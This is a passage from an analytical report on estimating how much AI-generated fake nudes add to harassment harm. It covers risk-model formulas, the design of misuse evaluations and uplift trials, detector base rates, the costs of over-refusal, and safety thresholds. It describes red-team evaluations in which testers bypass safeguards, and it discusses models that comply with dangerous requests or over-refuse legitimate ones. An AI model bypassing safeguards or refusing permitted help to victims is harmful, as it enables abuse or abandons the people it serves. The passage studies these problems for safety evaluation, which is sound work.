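More coverage would not be a good remedy. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite their earlier finding that suicides rise by 8 to 18% in the one or two months after media reports of a celebrity's suicide. Because of results like this, guidelines ask journalists to leave out methods and avoid simple explanations. A newspaper that follows them may reasonably decide not to report a death at all, which makes the news record even less complete.

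Reviews that cover every death are a better source. England requires one whenever anyone under 18 dies, drawing on information from family, friends, police, schools and doctors. Wong and colleagues used data from these reviews. Reviewers could also record whether anyone had shared or threatened to share a sexual image, whether it was real, and how they know. If 1.7% of young people in England are victims of AI-involved image abuse, the relative risks in the table imply that two to eight of the roughly 120 who die by suicide each year would be victims. That is too few for a statistical estimate, but investigators could look into each case and ask what other means the abuser had already tried or had available.

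## Combining the figures into an estimate

Australia is a good place to try the whole formula, because Cubitt and colleagues measured both what share of adolescents there had been victims of image sharing (6.4%) and how often AI was involved (26%). Among one million Australians reaching 18, roughly three years' worth, these percentages give about 16,600 victims of AI-involved sharing, which is *A*.

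The unit of harm is a typical incident of image sharing without AI, such as a classmate passing round a real nude. The estimate counts one incident per victim, although most victims experienced more than one. It covers only image sharing, so *f* leaves out anyone who would otherwise have spread a rumour. If many people would have done so, the result overstates the change in harassment as a whole.

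### Three cases

| Case | f | k | M = 16,600 × (k − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes mostly replace other image sharing and do less harm | 0.9 | 0.6 | about −5,000 |
| Half of the fakes replace other image sharing, and the harm is equal | 0.5 | 1 | 8,300 |
| Fakes seldom replace other image sharing and do more harm | 0.1 | 1.3 | about 19,900 |

The results measure harm, not the number of victims. In the last case, AI adds as much harm as 19,900 typical leaks, but only about 14,900 more adolescents become victims.

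Of the three inputs, only *A* is a measurement, and it comes from about 31 respondents. It may be too low, because Cubitt and colleagues counted a case as not involving AI if the victim did not know, and because some respondents had not yet turned 18. Careless answers could have made it too high.

The values of *f* have weaker support, because each depends on a different guess about why reports of online solicitation fell between the Australian surveys of 2021 and 2026. The data give no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9. Nobody has measured *k* for fake images, so its three values are only illustrative. The figure of 8,300 is only the middle row of a table, so it should not be quoted as a finding.

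### How the result can be negative

In the case with the negative result, 90% of the 16,600 incidents, or about 14,900, would have happened without AI, each with a harm of 1. With AI, all 16,600 happen with an average harm of 0.6, for a total of about 10,000. Total harm therefore falls by about 5,000, even though nearly 1,700 more adolescents are victims.

*M* is negative only if the fakes replace something worse, such as leaks of real nudes, which the victims could not dismiss as fake. If the makers would otherwise have posted crude edits that do a third as much harm as a leak, the deduction is 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.3, and *M* is about +5,000 instead of −5,000.

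A leak also requires a real nude. A former boyfriend may have one, but a classmate who starts from an Instagram picture usually does not. The negative case is therefore believable for former partners who have real images and use fakes anyway, but hard to believe for users of "nudify" apps in general, because the appeal of these apps is that they work on ordinary photographs.

### Which uncertainty matters most

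The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time. The range for *A* combines the sampling errors of the two percentages used to calculate it.

| Input | Range | M | Width of the range for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,400 to 22,800 | 5,200 to 11,400 | 6,200 |
| k | 0.6 to 1.3 | 1,660 to 13,280 | 11,620 |
| f | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1,660 to 14,940 | 13,280 |

Uncertainty about *f* affects *M* most and sampling error in *A* least, though the order of *f* and *k* is not secure. A change of 0.1 in either moves *M* by 1,660, so whichever has the wider range affects *M* more, and the range for *k* is only an illustration. If *k* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, it would matter more than *f*. Sampling error in *A* can change the size of *M* but not its sign, and it matters more when *k* and *f* are far apart. With *k* at 1.3 and *f* at 0.1, it gives *M* a range of about 12,500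 to 27,400.

A study is worth paying for if its result could change a decision. Suppose a government would fund a support service for victims if *M* were above 5,000. In the middle case, sampling error in *A* never takes *M* below 5,000, so a larger survey would not affect the decision. Finding that *f* is 0.7 or more, or that *k* is 0.8 or less, would change it.

The most valuable study would therefore follow makers of fakes after they lose access to a tool, but it would be slow and expensive. The cheapest useful step is to separate fake images from real ones in the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues. Its respondents were adults, but even a rough *k* for adults would be better than a guess. Quadrupling the Australian survey's sample would halve the sampling error in *A*, but would be worth the money mainly if the researchers also asked the 125 or so victims of AI-involved sharing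 how badly it had affected them.

### How risk modellers handle cyberattacks

Researchers who study AI-assisted hacking also have to combine a few measurements with many guesses. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a French non-profit, is the first author of two December 2025 papers on the problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, written entirely by members of SaferAI, sets out a method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), with co-authors from Cisco, RAND and several universities, applies it to nine kinds of attack. The same people led both papers, so the second is not an independent test of the method.

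The method starts with *scenarios*, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. In one, a fairly skilled gang holds a small company's files to ransom. Hundreds of combinations are possible, so the researchers kept those that were common, realistic and likely to change with AI. The expected damage in a year is

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

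An attack succeeds only if all of its steps work, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances for each step. If ten steps each succeed 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 35% of the time. If AI raised each step to 95%, the attack would succeed 60% of the time.

The researchers first filled in these numbers for a *baseline* in which AI gives attackers no real help, and a specialist reviewed each one. As a test, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.

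They then chose, as *indicators* of what a model can do, two sets of hacking tasks that they could rank by difficulty. To connect the indicators with the damage, they used *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting judgements where data are missing. They asked, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain step if a given task were the hardest its model could solve. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts discussed their answers and then estimated again. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from these ranges, produced a spread of possible results instead of a single figure.

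Nine of the 43 specialists the team approached took part. They covered only the ransom attack on small companies, for which each gave 50 estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five invented experts. On the scenario that both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities.

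The AI models of late 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven scenarios and lowered it in two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to how those experts set their ranges. For example, a baseline might have a best guess of 10 attacks and a plausible range of 2 to 100. One standard formula for the average is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6, which gives about 24. If a simulated expert then raises the best guess to 12 for attackers with AI but gives a narrow range of 8 to 16, the average falls to 12, even though the best guess has risen. An estimate of marginal harm from harassment could turn negative in the same way if the analyst allowed for rare, terrible outcomes among leaks but not among fakes.

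Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that other experts could see exactly where they disagree, which is also a good reason to put numbers on *f* and *k*.

### What carries over to harassment

Suppose every *f* between 0.1 and 0.9 is equally likely, as is every *k* between 0.6 and 1.3, and that the two are independent. Allowing for sampling error in *A* as well, *M* has a 90% chance of lying between about −1,000 and 17,000, and an 8% chance of being negative. This range is narrower than the one from −5,000 to 19,900 because *f* and *k* are unlikely to be extreme at the same time. But the 8% depends on the range for *k*, which is invented. If *k* cannot be below 0.9, the chance of a negative result is zero.

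Elicitation could improve both ranges. School counsellors, police officers and helpline staff could each estimate how many of 100 pupils who shared an AI-made nude would otherwise have shared a real or edited one. These professionals mostly see reported cases, so the panel should also include young people who have made fakes and can answer anonymously. If the panellists' answers follow the same pattern as the cyber experts', they will agree more about *f*, which cannot exceed 1, than about *k*, which has no upper limit.

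Treating an attack as a long chain of steps is less useful for harassment than for hacking. Breaking into a company's network can fail at many points, and a model that helps at the hardest of them can change the outcome. Making a fake nude takes minutes, so the number of incidents depends mostly on how many people want to make one, which tests of a model's ability don't measure. Price, ease of access and the strength of safeguards would be better indicators than image quality.

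Separate scenarios also make it easy to miss substitution. If a gang switches from fraud to ransom attacks, the ransom scenario gains an attacker, but the drop in fraud may go unrecorded. For harassment, *f* measures this kind of switch, so leaving it out would badly distort the estimate. Murray and colleagues also express all harm in dollars for simplicity, and harassment has no equally convenient unit.

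Harassment researchers can ask the victims, which is one advantage they have over researchers who study hacking. Hackers do not publish their failures and companies often hide successful attacks, so Murray and colleagues had to estimate even the baseline number of cyberattacks from sparse and contradictory sources.

### What a single total conceals

A total for image sharing leaves out threats, which may affect more people. According to eSafety's *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*, a summary from Australia's online safety regulator, more than one in ten adolescents had experienced sexual extortion, and 41.4% of those had faced digitally manipulated material. That is more than 41,000 per million adolescents, about two and a half times *A*. Some of the material may have been ordinary photo editing, and some of these adolescents will also be among the 16,600, but an estimate of sharing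 alone still misses a large part of the problem.

An average also hides how much harm varies between victims. Umbach and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 957 victims of image-based abuse, in which 61.1% reported negative feelings and the rest reported neutral or positive ones, such as finding it funny. *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (Australian Institute of Criminology, 2025) cites a review of 12 studies that found effects on children ranging from anxiety and shame to self-harm and suicide.

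Suppose 99 of every 100 victims suffer one unit of harm and the hundredth suffers 50. The average is 1.49, and the hundredth victim accounts for a third of the total harm. A random sample of 31 victims has a 73% chance of including no such severe case, and would then give an average of 1. Both SaferAI papers suggest modelling rare, extreme losses separately, and an estimate of harassment should likewise report severe cases, including deaths, separately from the rest.

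The total also doesn't show how the harm is divided between boys and girls. In the Australian survey, 5.0% of boys and 7.5% of girls were victims of image sharing. Of those victims, 37.5% of the boys and 19.7% of the girls reported that AI was involved. If half of the million are girls, about 9,400 boys and 7,400 girls are victims of AI-involved sharing. But with the rough values of *f* from the two Australian surveys, 0.4 for boys and 0 for girls, and *k* at 1, the marginal harm is about 5,600 for boys and 7,400 for girls. Girls then bear more of the added harm even though fewer of them are victims of AI-involved sharing, but better values of *f* could easily reverse this.

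Other evidence also suggests that women and girls bear a heavier burden, even though surveys about AI-generated images find more male victims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI-generated intimate imagery as overwhelmingly targeting women and girls, and Fontana and colleagues found that the targets of Grok's images on X were mostly feminine-presenting people. An analyst should therefore calculate *A*, *f* and *k* separately for each sex before adding up the results.

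Some of the harm falls on people who were not targeted. In a UN study of more than 640 women in public roles in 119 countries, 6% had been the subject of deepfakes or manipulated images (Euronews, 2026). The study described online attacks on these women as often deliberate and coordinated attempts to silence them. If a councillor resigns over a fake, her voters lose a representative, and a questionnaire about her own distress would not measure that loss.

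Adding different kinds of harm together requires weights, which can determine whether the estimate is positive or negative. Suppose the average fake causes three weeks of severe distress and one week of missed school, while the average leak causes two weeks of each. If a week of either counts the same, *k* is 4/4, or 1. If distress counts double, *k* is 7/6, and if missed school counts double, it is 5/6. With *f* at 0.9 and *A* at 16,600, *M* is about +4,400 when distress counts double and about −1,100 when missed school does, although the victims' experiences are the same in both calculations.

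Weights set by the public would reflect its assumptions about victims. Eaton and colleagues showed 1,925 adults in the US, the UK and Australia digitally generated nude images that differed in the gender and race of the person depicted. Participants thought that creating and sharing the fakes harmed women more than men, Eaton (2025) reported in a column about the experiment. They may have been right, since women do report worse effects, or they may have assumed that such images don't bother men much. If an analyst has already measured the harm to men and women separately, applying the public's weights as well would count the difference twice. Victims are a better source for the weights, and the analyst should publish results for more than one set of weights.

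### Checking someone else's estimate

- Look for a subtraction. A count of AI-involved incidents with nothing taken off for what would have happened anyway is not an estimate of marginal harm.
- Find the baseline and its date. "Without AI" might mean photo editors only, or every model except the newest.
- Check that *f* and *k* use the same unit, and that the estimate allows for substitutes that do more or less harm than that unit.
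- Separate the measurements from the guesses, and find out how many people each measurement comes from. A large survey may contain only a few dozen relevant victims.
- See whether the analyst treated fakes and other incidents alike, with the same questions, the same time since the abuse and the same allowance for extreme cases.
- Move *f* and *k* by 0.2 in each direction. If the conclusion changes, it depends on the analyst's judgement more than on the data.
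- Ask who chose the weights, and whether the estimate shows severe cases and each sex separately.
- Be as suspicious of a negative result as of a huge one. It should come with evidence that the people who made fakes would otherwise have done something worse.

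## Designing misuse evaluations for harassment

A *misuse evaluation* tests how much a model would help someone who wants to do harm. Developers can run one before release, when there are no victims to survey. It cannot measure *f* or *k*, the weakest inputs in the Australian estimate, because both depend on what people do outside a laboratory. It can measure uplift, but only by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The scores for abusive content in OpenAI's *system cards*, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, do not measure uplift.

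### What refusal tests measure

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. It does not measure whether the model's compliance gives a harasser anything new. Writing "nobody likes you" on request and turning a class photograph into a convincing fake nude each count as one failure. Any pupil could have written the message without the model, but he probably could not have made the image.

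The score also depends heavily on the choice of requests. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent reports the share of conversations in which the model produced nothing that company policy disallows. On a standard set of conversations, ChatGPT agent scored 1.000 for "hate", a category that included threatening harassment. On a harder set, it scored 0.803 for threatening harassment alone, failing about one time in five, while the older model o3 scored 0.672. Neither of ChatGPT agent's scores measures the share of real harassers who would get what they asked for.

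OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card from August, has results for eight categories from a similarly difficult set, but none is called harassment. Threatening harassment may again be part of "hate", but readers cannot separate it from the rest of that category. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.982 for hate and the model it replaced scored 0.965. All the scores in that row would fit a test of 57 conversations, in which case the two models differ by one conversation. Even a perfect score on 57 conversations is compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%. OpenAI warns that it built the set from cases its models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

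Real harassers can also try again. If a model complies with 5% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a stricter test, with attackers who adapt to the model's answers, which the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all of a given number of attempts. This measures harassment risk better than a per-request compliance rate does, because one fake may be enough to harm the target.

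The same card covers conversations about self-harm and violence that reveal a harmful purpose only when read as a whole. Harassment often has this structure. Somebody might ask for a friendly note to a former girlfriend, then for one that mentions her new street, and then for fifty more from different senders. An evaluator who scored each request separately would find little wrong.

Academic benchmarks can have the same limitation. *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two older models produced abuse or refused in simulated conversations between a harasser and a victim, but not whether the models gave a human harasser any uplift.

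A model's refusal rate can change while its ability stays the same. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, tested without its external filters, that rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. A refusal score therefore applies only to the safeguards in place during the test, and a developer has to repeat the test whenever they change.

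Measuring how long testers take to get past safeguards is more informative than counting refusals. In the evaluation Clymer and colleagues propose, testers try to get answers to a fixed set of harmful requests while the developer records how long they take. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the same model would give without safeguards). Testers who break the rules keep their accounts, but a separate team estimates the delay a ban would have caused, and the developer adds it to their time.

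For harassment, this scale needs another reference point. An insult as good as the unguarded model's would score 1, even if the harasser could have written it unaided in ten seconds. To find out what the model adds, the developer has to watch people attempt the task without it.

### Designing an uplift trial

In some biology evaluations, people estimate what they could have done without the model. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of one such exercise in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's system card. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5.

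Such estimates are cheap, and they come from people who have just done the work. But someone who has spent two days with a capable assistant may underrate what a search engine and a patient colleague could have achieved. An uplift trial replaces the estimate with a control group. For harassment, it could run as follows:

1. **Choose the comparison.** To measure what generative AI adds, the control group uses tools from before 2022. To measure what one new model adds, it uses the best models already available.
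2. **Recruit ordinary adults.** Professional designers and security experts would succeed too easily with older tools. Many people who make fakes are minors, but researchers should not train minors to do it, so adults aged 18 to 25 are the closest reasonable substitute.
3. **Invent the targets.** Each target is a fictional adult with a computer-generated face, a short biography and a few ordinary pictures. The researchers check that neither the name nor the face matches a real person.
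4. **Assign participants at random.** Before doing so, the researchers sort people by their experience with photo editing and AI, so that each group receives a similar mix. Both groups get the same short lesson, and the AI group gets the model in addition to everything the control group has.
5. **Set harmless versions of the tasks.** One task is to make a believable picture of the target asleep at a desk. Another is to write a silly rumour about the target in the voices of ten different acquaintances. These require much the same skills as abuse, but nobody has to produce a sexual image or a threat.
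6. **Record time and volume.** The researchers note when each participant produces each usable result, and stop everyone after the same period, such as an hour.
7. **Have blinded raters judge quality.** Three raters see the pictures in random order, mixed with real photographs, without knowing who made them or how. A picture succeeds if at least two raters believe it is real.

An independent ethics committee should approve the plan before recruitment begins. It would need to know how participants can withdraw, who will support anyone the tasks upset, and when the researchers will delete the material. Participants should work on computers that cannot post online. The researchers should publish success rates but not the most effective instructions, and explain afterwards why they ran the trial.

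Participants in the control group may use generative AI without noticing, because many photo editors and search engines now contain it. If half of them did so and succeeded as often as the AI group, the measured uplift would be half the true uplift. Researchers could install older software that lacks these features and record participants' screens to detect any remaining use.

Blinding can also fail if raters recognise a model's style. After scoring, each rater should guess which tool produced each item. If the guesses are much better than chance, the quality scores may partly reflect what the raters think of AI. Raters who know that some pictures are fake will also be more suspicious than classmates would be. An obvious edit can still hurt its target, as it did the girl whose badly edited picture went round a school bus, so raters should judge how embarrassing a picture would be as well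 as whether it looks real.

Harmless tasks also have a drawback, because a model that refuses to edit a photo to undress a real person may still edit one to show that person asleep at a desk. The trial therefore measures what the model could do for a harasser who had already bypassed its safeguards. The developer can separately measure how long it takes to bypass them and combine the two results.

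### How many participants it needs

The number of participants depends mainly on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. If *p₁* is the success rate in the control group and *p₂* the rate in the AI group, the number needed in each is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist and 80% chance of finding one that does. For a rise from 30% to 50%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04, or about 90.

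| Success in the control group | Success in the AI group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 21 |
| 30% | 50% | 90 |
| 30% | 40% | 353 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,374 |

If 15% of participants drop out, the researchers should recruit about 106 per group to finish with 90.

A trial of this size gives only a rough measurement. If it found rates of 30% and 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 6 to 34 percentage points. If the true difference were 10 points, the trial would fail to detect it about 70% of the time. A developer who tests 180 people and announces "no significant uplift" may therefore have a model that provides substantial uplift. The developer should also report the interval so that readers can see how large an effect the trial could have missed.

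The time limit affects the result as much as the number of people does. The AI group might be far ahead after five minutes, but the control group might have nearly caught up after forty hours. Reporting success at several time points avoids relying on a single limit and provides the success curves that the time-cost model requires.

### What a trial cannot measure

Participants in an uplift trial attempt the task because a researcher asked them to, so the trial cannot show whether making harassment easier leads more people to do it.

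Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm from the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm of each success, much as Murray and colleagues do for cyberattacks. A trial measures only the chance of success. Suppose 100 pupils a year would try to make a fake without AI and 30% would succeed, causing 30 incidents. If AI raises the success rate to 50%, there are 50 incidents, an increase of 20. But if the tool also leads another 200 pupils to try, there are 150 incidents, an increase of 120, of which the trial would have detected a sixth.

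A different experiment could hint at whether easier tools tempt more people to harass others. Participants would play a game in which an opponent, secretly a computer program, cheats them. They could then ignore it, complain, or circulate an edited picture mocking the opponent's cartoon character. Half of them, chosen at random, would have a button that makes the picture instantly, and the others would have to draw it. If far more people with the button took revenge, ease would have affected whether people retaliate as well as how well they do it. The size of the effect would be a poor guide to real harassment, because mocking a cartoon character is much less serious than harming a classmate. An ethics committee would also have to approve the deception.

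A trial also does not show what the unsuccessful participants would have done next. In real life some of them would have spread a rumour instead, so uplift cannot replace *f*. Real harassers know their targets, can work for weeks and can ask friends for help, so a trial with strangers and invented people may understate what they achieve with either set of tools.

### Monitoring real requests

After release, a developer can look for harassment in users' requests to the model. This captures attempts that a trial misses, but harassment is probably rare among requests to a general assistant, so even an excellent detector may flag more harmless requests than harassing ones.

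Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harassing, and a detector catches 99% of harassing requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million requests:

- 100 are harassing, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 are not, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Of the 10,098 flags, 99 are correct, or about one in a hundred. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take a person 337 hours, nearly all of it spent on innocent requests. A developer who published the number of flags as a count of harassing requests would overstate the true number about a hundredfold.

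In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harassing, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *e* the share of other requests that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × e)

Reducing the false flags would change the result much more than catching the last 1% of harassing requests, which would barely affect it. If the error rate were 0.01% instead of 1%, about half of the flags would be correct.

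The next table keeps the original detector and changes only where the developer uses it.

| Share of requests that are harassing | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 3 in 100 | 75% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

The last row shows how a detector can perform very well in development but fail in use. Test sets often contain about as many harmful examples as harmless ones, and 99% of the detector's flags on such a set are correct. The third row is closer to Grok's image feature on X, where researchers confirmed abuse in 3% of the image conversations they sampled. Monitoring is therefore much more practical for an image editor that accepts photographs of people than for a general chatbot.

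Combining several requests from one account also helps. OpenAI describes a safeguard of this kind, called "safety context", that combines signals from different conversations. If errors are independent, an innocent user who makes 20 requests has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting three or more false flags. But errors often aren't independent. A helpline worker who pastes in threats all day could set off the detector every time, and would look more suspicious than a boy who asks for one fake nude. Repeated flags should therefore lead to a human review of the account rather than an automatic ban.

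### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refuses every request containing abusive language will fail victims, researchers and writers, who often need help with the same words a harasser would use. A victim may want to know whether a threat is a crime, or need help describing a fake to the website that hosts it. A researcher may want to sort ten thousand abusive posts, and a novelist may need to write a convincing bully.

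A test can measure this with matched pairs of requests. In each pair, one request is for help with abusive material that already exists, such as a complaint that quotes a threat, and the other is for a new threat to a particular person. The model passes only if it helps with the first request and declines the second. In the invented example below, two models each receive 10,000 requests that involve abusive material, of which 100 come from harassers.

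| | Strict model | Less strict model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harassing requests | 99% | 95% |
| Refuses legitimate requests | 40% | 2% |
| Harassing requests that succeed | 1 | 5 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 3,960 | 198 |

The strict model scores better on a refusal test because it stops four more harassing requests, but it also turns away 3,762 more people with a legitimate need. Whether that is worthwhile depends on uplift. If the four harassers wanted insults, they could write their own, and the refusals would achieve almost nothing. If they wanted realistic nudes of classmates, stopping them could prevent serious harm, and few people have a legitimate reason to ask for such a picture.

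OpenAI tests for over-refusal. According to its card, GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessors at both handling harmful requests safely and helping with legitimate ones. Developers do not always have to sacrifice one for the other, although an overall result like this could still hide poor treatment of harassment victims.

When OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity, it acknowledged the "friction for benign users" and let them retry on less capable models, according to the model's card. This fallback makes sense for hacking, where a weaker model is less dangerous, but it would not protect people from harassment, because a weaker model can write a cruel message perfectly well.

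Anthropic lets organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for a version of its model with fewer restrictions, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). A similar scheme could serve helplines and university researchers who study abuse. But a 13-year-old victim has no organisation to vouch for her and needs help that evening, so the ordinary model has to be able to help her.

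### Thresholds for rare catastrophes

Many AI companies have safety frameworks, which state how dangerous a model must be before the company adds protections or halts a release. Anterola and colleagues focus on the three risks that the main companies track: cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists the same three tracked categories, with chemical weapons added to the biological one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for the other two. None of the three categories covers harassment.

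The July 2025 version of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not set a threshold for harassment either. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions. A company can add other risks to its assessment, but it sets its own acceptable level of risk.

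American state laws also focus on disasters. Anterola and colleagues note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. In California, the property damage must come from a single incident. If each fake nude did $5,000 of harm, 200,000 of them would do a billion dollars of harm, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

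Raman and colleagues object to this focus, arguing that companies risk "over-indexing on specialized thresholds" while neglecting harms that existing models already cause. Their list of intolerable risks includes non-consensual intimate imagery. The objection is strong for harassment, because it injures many people but each injury is too small to meet the thresholds in a framework for catastrophes.

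Leaving harassment out of the frameworks is defensible, however. They can require a company to stop developing or releasing a model, which suits a possible epidemic but is a blunt response to insults. Companies already forbid harassment in their usage rules, and police, schools and courts can deal with individual cases. Covering every harm would also spread a small safety team's attention more thinly.

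A rule against harassment doesn't set a limit on how much of it a company will accept. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.914 on disallowed sexual content, a broader category than fakes of real people, which was significantly worse than its predecessor's 0.970. OpenAI released it with an extra filter to stop graphic material from reaching users. That may have been a sound decision, but outsiders can't tell from the published score how low a score would have delayed the release.

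Marginal harm is easier to measure for harassment than for biological weapons, where Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold. Harassment is far more common, so researchers can survey victims, run trials and observe what happens when access to models changes. Current estimates are poor mainly because nobody has collected the right data.

A useful threshold would include a baseline, a measure and a consequence. For example, a company might promise not to offer an image model for download if, after half an hour, novices using it succeed at least 20 percentage points more often than novices using the tools of 2021. Companies often leave out the baseline. In the comparison by Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world "without generative AI" as its baseline, but OpenAI's two cyber thresholds have none.

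The company should also set the threshold before it sees the results. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's biology scores rose without crossing its next threshold, and that readers cannot tell what score would have crossed it. If a harassment threshold were equally unclear, a company could decide after each test that the latest increase was acceptable.

### Acting before the marginal harm is known

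Waiting for a good estimate of marginal harm can do harm, because a study that follows users for a year leaves that year's victims unprotected. Raman and colleagues recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds and caution when data are scarce. But caution also does harm if it means refusing to help people who have been harassed, so a developer needs a way to weigh these harms against each other.

A rough calculation is often enough to decide whether a safeguard is justified. Suppose a developer thinks its image model is equally likely to add 1,000 fake nudes a year or none, and that a filter would prevent half of any it adds. The filter then prevents 250 incidents a year on average (0.5 × 1,000 × 0.5). If it also blocks 5,000 legitimate requests a year, it is worth having as long as one fake nude does more harm than 20 blocked requests. Most people would say it does. If the 1,000 incidents were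 rude messages that people could easily write themselves, the same filter would be hard to justify.

A developer should act early when each victim could be severely harmed and few people have a legitimate use for what the safeguard blocks. Sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented meet both conditions. So do sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to generate whatever the marginal harm. A developer should be slower to block harsh or abusive language in general, because the uplift is often small and many legitimate users need help with it.

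Whether the developer can reverse the decision also matters. A company can later relax a filter on its own website if it proves too strict, but an open release is permanent. A credible report that testers can easily make convincing fakes of real people should therefore be enough to delay an open release, even if nobody knows how many users would make them.

Early action can also produce the missing evidence. A company introducing a new filter on a hosted service could start in a few randomly chosen regions and extend it to the rest some weeks later. This would create the sudden change in access that researchers need to estimate *f*, and they could survey both sets of regions during those weeks. The delay would be hard to defend for sexual images of children, which the company should block everywhere at once. But many companies already introduce less urgent changes in stages.
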